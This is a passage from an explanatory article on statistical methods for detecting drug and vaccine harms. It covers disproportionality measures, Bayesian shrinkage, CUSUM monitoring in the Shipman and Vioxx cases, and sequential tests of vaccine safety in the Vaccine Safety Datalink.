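An IC of 1 means about twice as many reports as expected, and an IC of 2 means about four times as many. The formula adds half a report to both the observed and expected counts. For the drug with 20 seizure reports, E is 4.3 and the IC is log₂(20.5/4.8), or 2.1. For the drug with one report, E is 0.2 and the IC is log₂(1.5/0.7), or 1.1.

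The effect is greatest when the expected count is tiny, which is common in these databases. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of one report where 0.01 was expected. The raw ratio is 100, and shrinkage reduces it to 2.94. A single report can never raise the estimate above 3, because the estimate approaches 1.5/0.5 as the expected count approaches zero.

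William DuMouchel's 1999 method, the gamma-Poisson shrinker, uses the whole database to estimate how much to shrink each ratio. It assumes that the true ratios for all drug–event pairs come from a mixture of two gamma distributions, typically a large group with ratios around 1 and a small group with higher ratios. The method fits the two distributions and their relative sizes to all the counts at once, then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate a probability distribution for each pair's true ratio. The *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM) is the geometric mean of that distribution, and EB05 is the value that the true ratio exceeds with 95% probability.

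Suppose 95% of pairs come from a gamma distribution with shape 10 and rate 10, which has a mean of 1, and 5% come from one with shape 1 and rate 0.25, which has a mean of 4. Before any reports come in, each drug has a 5% chance of belonging to the second group. Twenty seizure reports raise that chance to 99% and give an EBGM of 4.5, while one report raises it only to 7% and gives an EBGM of 1.1.

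The table applies common alert thresholds to both drugs. *Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer* (2026) used similar thresholds for all four measures. The chi-square statistic in the first row tests whether the count differs from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the 5% significance level.

| Measure | Common rule for an alert | 20 of 1,000 reports | 1 of 50 reports |
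|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 3 or more reports, PRR of at least 2, chi-square of at least 4 | 5.0, chi-square 58: alert | 5.0, chi-square 3.2: no alert |
| ROR | 3 or more reports, lower 95% limit above 1 | 5.1, lower limit 3.2: alert | 5.1, lower limit 0.7: no alert |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | 2.1, lower limit 1.4: alert | 1.1, lower limit −2.7: no alert |
| EBGM | EB05 above 2 | 4.5, EB05 3.0: alert | 1.1, EB05 0.6: no alert |

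All four rules agree here, but they can disagree in intermediate cases. With three reports, the PRR and ROR rules raise an alert if the expected count is about 1 or less, while the IC rule requires it to be below about 0.35. So if reports of some event arrive steadily at four times the expected rate, the PRR and ROR rules raise an alert at the third report and the IC rule at the fifth, which takes two thirds longer. *Pharmacovigilance study of GLP-1 receptor agonists for metabolic and nutritional adverse events* (2024) describes the same trade-off, with Bayesian measures detecting fewer associations than the ROR and PRR. The difference matters most for a new drug, when early warning would be most useful, and hardly matters for a drug with thousands of reports.

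### Thousands of pairs at once

A regulator checks every drug against every event. The dataset in *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2025) covers six statins and 6,039 events, which makes about 36,000 pairs for one small family of drugs. If each pair had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, there would be about 900 false alarms.

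Huang and colleagues introduced likelihood ratio tests in 2011 to deal with this problem. For each event, the analyst calculates a log-likelihood ratio, as in Wald's test, but estimates the raised reporting rate from the data. The result is 15.1 for the drug with 20 seizure reports and 0.8 for the drug with one. The analyst takes the largest value across all the drug's events. They then simulate many datasets in which the drug's reports follow the same mix of events as the whole database, and record the largest value in each. The test raises an alert only if the real maximum exceeds 95% of the simulated ones. The chance of any false alarm for that drug is then about 5%, however many events the analyst checks.

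A less strict alternative is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alerts that are false. The study of ROS1 inhibitors did this with a standard correction to its significance tests. Shrinkage also helps limit false alerts, since many of the most extreme ratios come from pairs with one or two reports. However, the IC's usual threshold does not guarantee any particular false discovery rate.

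### How often the alerts are right

To measure a detection method's accuracy, researchers need a list of reactions that proved real, with the date each became official. Without the dates, they may credit a method with detecting side effects that doctors were already reporting because they had read about them. Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, built such a list for 69 drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016. It contains 2,337 reactions that manufacturers added to the drugs' US labels between 2016 and 2019. The researchers, who work for the drug company GSK, ran each method every quarter on the reports received up to then, and counted a success only if the alert came before the label change.

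The ordinary IC gave advance warning of 50.1% of the reactions. Of its alerts on the test list, 16.1% were correct, or about five false alerts for every correct one. It also raised an alert at some point for a quarter of the *negative controls*, events the researchers assumed were unrelated to the drug.

Chance cannot explain that many false alerts. The IC's threshold allows at most about a 2.5% chance of a false alarm per check, and over 16 quarterly checks that might rise to about 10%. Some of the alerts counted as false were probably right, because the negative controls could include side effects that were already on the label. The rest must come largely from biases in who reports what, which shrinkage does not remove.

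An earlier European project, IMI-PROTECT, found that the IC had a sensitivity of 30% and a precision of 18%, using older data and a smaller list without dates. It also found that the choice of threshold often mattered more than the choice of method. In the 2026 review by Tan and colleagues, for example, their own method raised an alert for all ten mental-health events examined with codeine in VigiBase, while DuMouchel's method and a likelihood ratio test did so for the same six. Their method required only that the ratio very probably exceed 1.001, whereas DuMouchel's required it to exceed 2.

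It is much less clear whether any of this saves time over having people read the reports. Haguinet and colleagues compared the timing of alerts with that of label changes, which come at the end of an investigation. They did not record when a human reviewer first became suspicious. Half the reactions produced an alert before the label changed, but reviewers may already have known about many of them when the alert came.

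### Borrowing from similar events

MedDRA's detail can hide a harm by splitting reports of it across several terms. If doctors send in six reports of sore mouths and staff code two under each of three terms, no term reaches the three-report minimum. Combining terms into broad groups can be just as bad, because reports of unrelated events dilute those of the real harm.

Haguinet and colleagues tried an intermediate method that scores how similar two terms are, from 0 to 1, by their positions in medical dictionaries. For each event, it starts with an average of the drug's ICs for similar terms, giving more weight to closer terms and to more precise estimates. It mixes this starting estimate with a vague one of no association, in case the similar terms are misleading, and then updates the mixture with the event's own reports.

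For one drug, the method raised an alert for mouth ulcers about two and a half years before the ordinary IC did. The term most similar to mouth ulcers was "aphthous ulcer", with a similarity of 0.96. For meningitis with another drug, the method drew on data for bacterial and aseptic meningitis, whereas the broad MedDRA group also included pneumonia and the common cold.

Across all 69 drugs, sensitivity rose from 50.1% to 57.0% and precision fell from 16.1% to 14.5%. Borrowing detected 162 more real reactions but raised roughly 1,750 more false alerts, about 11 for each extra reaction. Alerts for real reactions came 1.75 quarters earlier on average, assuming that any reaction a method missed would have been found just after the study ended. When both methods found a reaction, they did so in the same quarter 70% of the time. Borrowing did best in the first years after approval, when each event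 has few reports of its own. Whether it is worth the extra false alerts depends on how quickly reviewers can dismiss them.

Other work aims to help reviewers decide which alerts to examine first. Two pairs may both raise an alert with a central estimate of 1.5, but an estimate with a plausible range of 1.45 to 1.65 is far more reliable than one with a range of 1.05 to 4.95. Tan and colleagues (2025) let the data determine how many gamma distributions to use, instead of fixing the number at two as DuMouchel did. This allows for several sizes of effect and for pairs that cannot occur, such as an injection-site reaction to a pill. In simulations, their method detected associations at least as well as existing methods did, and it estimated the strength of associations better than nearly all of those methods.

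The method's estimates still need careful interpretation. In the FDA's data, it shrank the ratio of actual to expected reports for oxycodone and developmental delay from 91 to below 25. There were 3,831 reports where 42 were expected, and with so many reports, chance would move the ratio by only about 3% either way. Shrinkage is meant to remove noise, but this ratio had very little. If the ratio is misleading, an unusual pattern of reporting is a more likely cause than chance.

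### Under-reporting, publicity and masking

Uniform under-reporting largely cancels out of the ratios, but it still delays alerts, as it does with a CUSUM. The remedy is to make reporting easier or more rewarding, which has sometimes worked. Reports rose sharply after 1986, when the British authorities put Yellow Cards in family doctors' prescription pads. A special scheme for HIV drugs brought in 207 reports in its first seven months, compared with 112 in the seven months before. The Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann, in Drug Safety Matters' *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, argues that most such efforts fail because doctors care about the patient in front of them, whom reporting doesn't help. He wants doctors to record reactions in the patient's electronic health record, where the information is also useful for treatment.

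Publicity is a worse problem because it raises reporting for one drug and one event, so the increase doesn't cancel out. Take a harmless drug with 1,000 reports, of which four mention seizures, the same 0.4% as for other drugs. If a news story makes people five times as likely to report seizures with this drug, there will be 20 such reports out of 1,016, and the PRR will rise from 1 to 4.9, almost the same as for the drug in the earlier example. De lists media attention and class-action lawsuits among the factors that affect reporting to the FDA. In Britain, reporting increased in the mid-1970s after the heart drug practolol was withdrawn, and again in 2000 during a meningitis vaccination campaign.

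The usual remedy is to repeat the analysis with only the reports that arrived before the publicity. This is why Haguinet and colleagues ignored alerts that came after a label change. But analysts can't simply throw away the later reports, because a news story may also prompt doctors to recognize real cases they had missed.

*Masking* has the opposite effect, hiding a real association because another product raises the event's rate in the comparison group. Suppose the database also contains a drug known for causing seizures, with 800 seizure reports out of 1,000. The comparison group now has 1,000 seizure reports out of 51,000, or about 2%. The PRR for the first drug, with its 20 seizure reports in 1,000, falls from 5 to 1.02, and the alert disappears. Analysts can correct this by removing the second drug's reports and recalculating, but they have to know which product to remove or try removing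 each of the largest contributors in turn.

Publicity about one of a drug's side effects can also mask the others. If a scandal over another reaction brings in 4,000 more reports for the first drug, its 20 seizure reports become 20 out of 5,000, and the PRR falls to 1. Analysts should leave out the reports of the publicized reaction before recalculating the PRR.

Some reports are duplicates, because a doctor and a manufacturer may both report the same patient. If three reports are enough for an alert, two patients and one duplicate can reach that number. Staff have to find and merge duplicates, which is hard when reports omit details.

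### From alert to investigation

Even a large, stable ratio doesn't prove that a drug causes an event. Many reports about a diabetes drug will mention high blood sugar because the patients have diabetes, whatever the drug does. Patients may also be taking other medicines that caused the event. The comparison group is a poor substitute for similar patients who did not take the drug, because it consists of people who took some other drug and had something go wrong.

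Reviewers therefore use an alert to decide where to look. They read the individual reports to check whether the event followed the first dose, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether something else explains it better. If they still suspect the drug, they turn to medical records or trials, which, unlike voluntary reports, show how many people took it. The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* says this further work may or may not lead to the conclusion that the product caused the event.

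Under the same guidance, a single well-documented report can be a signal, particularly if the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again, or if the event is extremely rare without the drug. None of the four measures would raise an alert for the drug with one seizure report in 50, but a good reviewer would still investigate if that patient had a second seizure after restarting the drug.

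Voluntary reports work best for events that are rare in people who don't take the drug, because then somebody is likely to suspect the drug. The limb malformations that thalidomide caused were so unusual that a few cases alarmed doctors. Reports worked less well for rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, because doctors seldom suspect a painkiller when a 65-year-old has a heart attack.

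## 1998 to 2007: Could monitoring have caught Shipman and Vioxx sooner?

Hospitals and health authorities record deaths, diagnoses and prescriptions whether or not anyone suspects a harm, so these records might reveal harms that voluntary reports miss. Two British scandals prompted statisticians to test the idea. Too many babies had died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, had murdered more than 200 patients, mostly older women, before police arrested him in 1998. Public inquiries examined both cases, and statisticians used the old records to check when the deaths would have stood out. Other researchers later did the same for rofecoxib (Vioxx).

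### Bristol and Shipman

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied Wald's sequential test to the records of three groups: Shipman's patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997, babies under one who had heart surgery in Bristol from 1984 to 1995, and adults treated by a team of heart surgeons in London.

A plain count of deaths would be unfair to a surgeon who takes the hardest cases, or to a doctor whose patients are very old. The researchers therefore used *risk adjustment*, which compares each outcome with the outcome expected for that kind of patient. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgical performance, shows how this works in a CUSUM. If a patient's expected probability of death is p, and the chart is designed to detect a rise in the odds of death by a factor of R, the patient adds

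ln(R / (1 − p + R × p)) after a death, or

−ln(1 − p + R × p) after a survival.

When R = 2, a death in an operation with a 2% risk of death adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts 0.02. If the risk is 30%, a death adds only 0.43 and a survival subtracts 0.26. A surgeon who accepts dangerous cases therefore gets less blame for each death and more credit for each survivor.

In Bristol, the test could have raised an alert once the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register, a national record of heart operations, was published. The test found nothing unusual about the London surgeons. For Shipman, the alert would have come in either 1985 or 1997, depending on which data the researchers used and whom they compared him with.

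*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a woman Shipman killed in January 1986 as the 65th of his 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. An alert at the end of 1985 would have come before at least 150 of the deaths, while one in 1997 would have come about a year before his arrest.

Shipman's death certificates contained ample evidence. Professor Richard Baker, who reviewed Shipman's career after his conviction, counted the certificates he had signed for people who died at home or at his practice, and compared the total with the number expected from other local doctors. By 1998 the excess among patients aged 65 and over was 224, almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry later confirmed. But nobody was compiling death rates for individual family doctors, so Spiegelhalter and Best call the 1985 alert only theoretically possible.

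### Eleven innocent doctors

A test that catches Shipman is of little use if it also wrongly flags thousands of other doctors, so the Shipman Inquiry commissioned a trial run from Imperial College London. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) used annual deaths from 1993 to 1999 among the patients of 1,009 family doctors. Age-adjusted death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors, and the records contained little else about the patients' health. To allow for differences they could not measure, the researchers assumed more variation between doctors than chance alone would produce, which statisticians call *overdispersion*.

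They then calculated how many standard deviations the deaths among each doctor's patients were above the expected figure each year. According to *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003), Shipman had about 10 excess deaths a year in the early 1990s, which put him 1.7 standard deviations above the expected figure. In 1998 he had nearly 40 excess deaths, which put him 6.6 standard deviations above it.

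A CUSUM chart designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations in death rates flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman. A chart designed to detect a rise of four standard deviations flagged Shipman and 11 others. Investigators found that many of the patients of those 11 doctors had died in care homes, which probably explained the high death rates. If the same proportions held for all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, the first design would flag about 860 innocent doctors over seven years, and the second about 290.

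The doctors behind these false alarms really did have high patient death rates, so chance was not the main cause. At least one had a higher rate than Shipman, so no threshold could have flagged him alone. Recording which patients lived in care homes would have helped more than any change to the statistics.

The stricter design was also slower, because on this scale a year's figure counts as evidence of harm only if it exceeds half the rise the chart is designed to detect. Shipman's figure of 1.7 in the early 1990s therefore counted as evidence of harm on the first chart but as evidence against it on the second. According to evidence submitted to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later investigation into the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester, the analysis that picked out 12 doctors would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about him.

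Detection has since become harder because British patients now register with a practice instead of an individual doctor. If four similar doctors share a practice, the number of deaths among all their patients has twice the standard deviation of the number among one doctor's patients. Ten excess deaths would then put the practice 0.85 standard deviations above the expected number, instead of 1.7 for a single doctor.

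### Heart attacks that nobody blamed on a painkiller

Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 until September 2004, when a trial found that it caused heart attacks and strokes. More than 80 million people had taken it by then. Results from an earlier trial, which reached the FDA in June 2000, had already shown heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. From then on, monitoring would have been most useful for showing whether people on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than similar people who took neither drug.

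Voluntary reports were badly suited to detecting this harm because heart attacks are so common. Suppose that 1% of older patients have one every year, and that a drug raises the risk by half. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see a heart attack among them every 16 months on average, instead of every two years. Nobody would notice the difference, and disproportionality analysis cannot reveal a harm unless doctors send in at least a few reports that name the drug.

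In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) searched VigiBase for reports of heart attacks in people taking Vioxx and found none before the last quarter of 2003. EB05, the cautious Bayesian estimate, passed the usual threshold of 2 in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market. Many more reports followed, and EB05 reached 48.5 in 2008. Of the 2,422 reports, 93% concerned heart attacks from before the withdrawal. Publicity, and perhaps lawyers looking for clients, had prompted people to report them years late.

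VigiBase may not have been quite as slow as this suggests. The researchers' list of search terms includes "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction", which MedDRA codes separately, so the search may have missed some earlier reports.

The same researchers examined European health records, which link each person's prescriptions to their diagnoses. By the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were 4.5 times as common while people were taking rofecoxib as when they were not. Getting such data takes six months to a year, so a team monitoring the drug at the time might have seen this in 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. The early figure was probably too high, since the method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users, and the ratio later fell to about 2.

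*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (Brown et al., 2007) replayed old insurance claims from nine US health plans through MaxSPRT, the version of Wald's test developed for vaccines. The test raised alerts for four of five known pairs of drug and side effect. Even with linked records from all nine plans, those alerts came between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began.

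The most careful attempt to date the rofecoxib alert is recent. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*, used British family doctors' records of people who had taken the drug at some point. They tried two designs:

- In a *nested case–control study*, they took 3,218 patients who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure, and matched them with 10,745 patients of similar age, sex and date who had not. They then compared how many in each group were currently taking rofecoxib.
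- In a *case-crossover study*, they compared each patient with themselves, asking whether the person was more likely to be on the drug in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. This cancels out anything about a person that stays the same, such as their genes.

The researchers ran both analyses on the first year of data, then on the first two years, and so on. The case-crossover analysis showed a statistically significant increase in risk after two years, and the case–control analysis after three. Over the whole period, the estimated increase was 83% in the case-crossover analysis and only 18% in the case–control analysis.

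The drug's growing popularity may explain part of that gap. When more people are starting a drug over time, a patient is more likely to be taking it in a later period than in an earlier one, even if the drug is harmless. This bias should be worst soon after launch, and the case-crossover estimate was much higher then, at almost four times the normal risk after two years. The case–control study avoids this bias by comparing patients on the same date. Its estimate was nearly the same after two years (48%) as after three (46%), but at two years there were too few cases to rule out chance.

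The case–control result is the more trustworthy of the two, but it would have arrived in May 2002 at the earliest. Rofecoxib's label had carried a warning about heart attacks since April. Monitoring could still have strengthened the case for withdrawing the drug, which stayed on sale for another two years.

### What two Boston hospitals could show

Linked records are often unavailable. Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, asked whether an aggregate series would have been enough without them. They ran a CUSUM on the monthly rate of heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals, using 1997 and 1998 as the baseline. The average in those years was 47.1 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of 2.8. They set the threshold for one false alarm every 50 months.

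The alert came in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch and a year after the launch of celecoxib, a similar drug. Admissions had reached 51.5 per 100,000, or 9% above the baseline. The paper calls this a rise of two standard deviations, although its own figures give about 1.6. A single alert is weak evidence, because with an average run length of 50 months there is roughly a 23% chance of a false alarm in the 13 months after the baseline period. But a second rise began in November 2000, and this time the CUSUM stayed above its threshold for four years.

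Concluding from this that rofecoxib users had more heart attacks risks the *ecological fallacy*, which is inferring something about individuals from a pattern among groups. Suppose the share of people taking a drug rises from 1% to 10%, and heart attacks in the same population rise from 100 to 110 a month. All ten extra patients may have been taking the drug, or none of them. The totals are the same either way, so more months of totals would not show which is true, but a record of which patients took the drug would.

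Something other than the drugs may have contributed to the increase. The Boston rate rose by 4.5% between 1997 and 1998, before either drug was on sale. In September 2000, European and American cardiologists adopted a broader definition of a heart attack, based on more sensitive blood tests, which would tend to increase the number of diagnoses. Brownstein and colleagues checked three other diagnoses as negative controls: appendicitis, aortic aneurysm, and pneumonia and influenza. None followed the same pattern as heart attacks, which makes it less likely that the hospitals were simply attracting more patients but can't rule out a change that affected only the diagnosis of heart attacks.

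The researchers put most weight on the CUSUM falling below its threshold within about a month of the withdrawal, because a new definition of heart attacks would still have applied after Merck stopped selling the drug. But a CUSUM carries past excesses forward. This one peaked at 16.5 in March 2003 and needed many months close to or below the baseline to come down again, so admissions must have started falling well before the withdrawal in September 2004. Rofecoxib prescriptions were falling by then too, from 25 million in 2001 to 20 million in 2003, so the decline is consistent with harm from the drug, although its close match with the date of withdrawal is mostly a coincidence.

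It is also doubtful that the drugs could have caused such a large rise. If users account for a share f of the heart attacks that would happen anyway, and the drug multiplies their risk by r, then

proportional rise in the total = f × (r − 1)

American pharmacies filled 52 million prescriptions for the two drugs in 2001. If each lasted a month, more than 4 million people, or 1.5% of the population, were taking one at any time. Because they were older than average, they might have had, say, 5% of the country's heart attacks without the drugs. Even if both drugs doubled the risk, the national total would rise by only 5%. Boston's heart attack admissions were 18.5% higher while rofecoxib was on sale than in the months before and after. Unless Boston doctors prescribed these drugs several times as often as doctors elsewhere, most of that rise had other causes.

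This *dilution* makes harms to small groups hard to detect in aggregate series. If users had been only 1.5% of those at risk, a doubling of their heart attacks would have raised the total by 1.5%, about a quarter of the monthly standard deviation. Researchers would have had to average more than five years of data to put that rise two standard errors above the baseline, and rofecoxib was on sale for only slightly longer than that. In linked records, the same harm would appear as a doubling of heart attacks among users, however few people took the drug, though researchers would still need enough users to rule out chance.

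### Knowing where to look

All these researchers knew in hindsight which doctor or drug to test and which outcome to count, and they could use that knowledge to choose a comparison group. The 12-year range in Shipman's alert date suggests how much such choices matter. A regulator in 1999 had no particular reason to look for a link between rofecoxib and heart attacks rather than between some other drug and some other disease. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, point out that a database with 15,000 drugs and 15,000 reactions contains 225 million pairs, any of which could raise a false alarm.

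Brown and colleagues included two drug-event pairs with no known link, and MaxSPRT raised no alert for either. That is reassuring, but two pairs are weak evidence that false alarms are rare. A test that raised false alarms for three quarters of harmless pairs would still raise none on two such pairs about 6% of the time.

The Imperial College study gives a better answer because it applied the same test to every doctor in the sample and reported how many others it flagged. Researchers in Massachusetts did something similar with 23,020 heart bypass operations between 2002 and 2007. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* reports that a risk-adjusted sequential test found six cases in which a hospital had an unusually high death rate for the year, compared with five in the state's own public reports. The researchers ran the test on every hospital and could check its results against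 the state's independent list.

Running a system on new data avoids hindsight. Since 2007, the Imperial group has used CUSUMs every month to monitor deaths from 122 diagnoses and procedures at all of England's general hospital trusts, without singling any out beforehand. According to the group's own paper, *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the resulting alerts were critical in triggering the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care.

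A search on that scale needs strict control of false alarms. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) report in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* that England's healthcare regulator was monitoring more than 200,000 indicators of excess deaths. They recommend paying attention to the false discovery rate, and illustrate the risk with HealthGrades, an American company that gave one star to hospitals that did significantly worse than expected and five stars to those that did significantly better. By chance alone, 5% of hospitals would fall into each group. The company reported 10% to 15% in each, so between a third and a half of those ratings were probably wrong.

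For drugs, the evidence is thinner. In *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, Coste and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies that searched health records for side effects and found them hard to compare. Only 9.9% reported performance separately for different kinds of drug exposure or outcome. So even 18 years after Merck withdrew rofecoxib (Vioxx), a regulator would have had little evidence for choosing a method to detect whether a painkiller raises the risk of heart attacks.

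## 2005 to 2026: Weekly vaccine surveillance with incomplete and biased data

Regulators have much better evidence about how to monitor vaccines. Since 2005, researchers at a network of American health plans have run sequential tests on new vaccines as the records came in, so hindsight could not influence their results. They have had to deal with problems that Wald's theory leaves out: medical records arrive late and sometimes change afterwards, and people who get vaccinated differ from people who don't.

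The Vaccine Safety Datalink is a network that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and four health plans set up in 1990 to link patients' vaccinations with their later diagnoses. Pressure for faster monitoring came partly from rofecoxib and partly from RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine. More than 500,000 American infants received RotaShield between late 1998 and its withdrawal in 1999, according to Davis. Studies found that it raised the risk of intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel, more than twentyfold between 3 and 14 days after vaccination. In 2005 the network began *rapid cycle analysis*, which tests newly updated records for harms every week or month. *Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) update on post-licensure safety monitoring* (Nelson, 2020) put the network's coverage at 12.1 million people a year, or about 3.7% of the US population.

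### Counting doses and diagnoses every week

Researchers choose a handful of possible harms before they look at any data. Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007) describe doing this for a new adolescent meningococcal vaccine in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*. They looked for harms that were serious, biologically plausible and already the subject of voluntary reports. The harms also had to be clearly defined, such as seizures rather than dizziness, because pilot work had suggested that vague outcomes would cause false alarms.

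Each harm has a *risk window*, the period after vaccination when the vaccine might cause it. In this study, the window was 42 days. Every week, each health plan supplied its numbers of vaccinations and diagnoses within the window, broken down by age, sex and week. Patients' records stayed with the plan. Davis thinks keeping these files small was essential, because researchers always want more variables, and every addition makes a weekly exchange harder to keep up.

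The researchers then compare the number of cases so far, c, with the number that the baseline rate predicts, μ. In Wald's test for a rise by a factor of r, the log-likelihood ratio is c × ln r − (r − 1) × μ. The trouble is that someone has to choose r in advance, and the network had already seen a poor choice reverse the conclusion. MaxSPRT, the maximized sequential probability ratio test, uses whichever r fits the data best. That is c/μ, the observed ratio, and substituting it gives

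c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

if c is greater than μ, and zero otherwise.

One of the outcomes for the meningococcal vaccine was a low platelet count. By week 12 there was one case, compared with 0.083 expected from the baseline rate, so the statistic was about 1.6, below the alert threshold of 2.86. A second case that week would have raised the statistic to 4.45 and triggered an alert. The second case came later, and by week 106, with two cases compared with 0.73 expected, the statistic was only about 0.75.

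Because MaxSPRT always uses the value of r that gives the strongest evidence of harm, chance alone is more likely to produce a high test statistic, and Wald's simple formula for the threshold no longer applies. Analysts instead compute the threshold numerically, and they must decide in advance when surveillance will end because the threshold depends on it. The flexibility raises the threshold only modestly. In the meningococcal study, it was 2.86 for outcomes where surveillance would stop at one expected case and 3.42 where it would stop at eight.

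Unlike a CUSUM, MaxSPRT never resets to zero, so it suits a harm that begins with the first dose. A team that expects a later change, such as a new manufacturing process, should restart the test or use a CUSUM.

Lieu and colleagues replayed the RotaShield data through the new test. It would have raised an alert in May 1999, after 16 weeks of surveillance, at about the time voluntary reports were starting to attract attention. For a rare and striking harm, rapid cycle analysis might have been no faster than observant doctors. Its advantage was a denominator, which the voluntary reports lacked.

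### Dividing the permitted false alarms among looks

Researchers can keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% with a single threshold for the whole of surveillance or with an *alpha-spending plan*. The plan sets in advance how much of that 5%, the permitted probability called alpha (α), they may use up by each look at the data. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes a common choice, which is to use it up in proportion to the information received. After a quarter of the planned cases, the researchers can have used at most a quarter of the 5%.

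*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A vaccine might cause an illness in the first 28 days after injection (the risk window), and researchers use the next 56 days for comparison. If the vaccine is harmless, each case has a one-in-three chance of falling in the risk window. The plan allows two looks at the data, with a false-alarm probability of at most 2.5% at the first.

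By the first look, four people have fallen ill. The probability that all four cases would fall in the risk window by chance is (1/3)⁴, or 0.012, which is within the 5% allowed for false alarms. The probability that three or more would is 0.11, well above that limit, so only four out of four can raise an alert. This uses 1.2 of the 5 percentage points and leaves 3.8 for the second look. If three more cases then arrive, the researchers look for the lowest threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm at either look below 5%. That threshold is five of the seven cases in the risk window, which brings the total chance to 4.9%.

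Using much of the allowed false-alarm probability early detects a large harm sooner but leaves less for detecting a small one, which takes more data. A flat MaxSPRT threshold can use some of that probability on alerts based on very little evidence. At a threshold of 2.86, a single case triggers an alert if it occurs while the baseline rate predicts fewer than about 0.02 cases. Kulldorff and Silva, in *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, found that requiring a minimum number of cases can both increase the chance of detecting a real harm and shorten the average wait. Ruling out one-case alerts leaves more false-alarm probability for later, which allows a lower threshold when the data are more informative.

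### Ten alerts, one of them real

The network's clearest success was with a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, which came into use in 2005. Seizures, nearly all caused by fever, peaked 7 to 10 days after vaccination. Doctors already knew that the older measles, mumps and rubella vaccine could cause seizures, but researchers were surprised to find that the combined vaccine carried 1.98 times the risk (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73) of the older vaccine given with a separate chickenpox injection. After further analyses confirmed the result, the CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months, unless the parents preferred the combined vaccine. Voluntary reports would have been a poor way to find a rise in such a familiar event, as with rofecoxib and heart attacks.

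Successes like this were rare. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) covers three years in which the network monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each. Of the ten alerts, one led to a change in national policy and nine proved spurious. If each of the 25 to 35 combinations of vaccine and outcome had a 5% chance of a false alarm, chance alone would have produced one or two. Most of the nine must therefore have had other causes, and the investigators found several, including inaccurate baseline rates, unsuitable comparison groups, changes in how doctors coded illnesses, and coding errors. They corrected some of these problems but considered others unavoidable.

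Nine false alarms in three years is still few enough for the network to investigate each one properly. The number is low because the network tests so few outcomes, whereas screening voluntary reports for every possible side effect produces thousands of false alerts.

It isn't always clear which alerts were false, as with those for Shingrix, a shingles vaccine for older adults that replaced a live vaccine called Zostavax. Nelson, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *Active Postlicensure Safety Surveillance for Recombinant Zoster Vaccine*, monitored 647,833 doses given in 2018 and 2019, running 19 monthly tests on each of ten outcomes. At the second test, there were three cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary, against an expected 0.6. The estimated risk was 5.25 times the baseline, which was statistically significant after adjustment for repeated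 testing and triggered an alert. By the end of 2019, there were six cases against an expected 4.83, and the ratio had fallen to 1.24. An alert for Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, also faded, from 36 cases against an expected 24 to 86 against an expected 96.

Early estimates of this kind are almost certain to be too high. When researchers expect 0.6 cases, only a count several times larger can cross the threshold, so any alert at that stage will come with a large ratio of observed to expected cases, even if the true increase is small.

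But the later figures did not rule out a harm either. When physicians read the medical charts, they found that three of the six patients had symptoms before vaccination. The expected number rested on just five cases among people who had received Zostavax, and at least two of those were also wrong. When only confirmed cases were counted, the estimated ratio was 1.56, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 18.62. *Off-Target Effects of Recombinant Zoster Vaccine* summarizes a separate study of 849,397 vaccinated people aged 65 and over, which put the ratio at 2.34, with about three extra cases per million doses. According to *Herpes Zoster Vaccines*, the FDA judged the evidence too weak to establish that Shingrix causes the syndrome but still added a warning to the prescribing information. At three extra cases per million, the doses that the network monitored would have caused about two cases,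 too few for its data to confirm or exclude.

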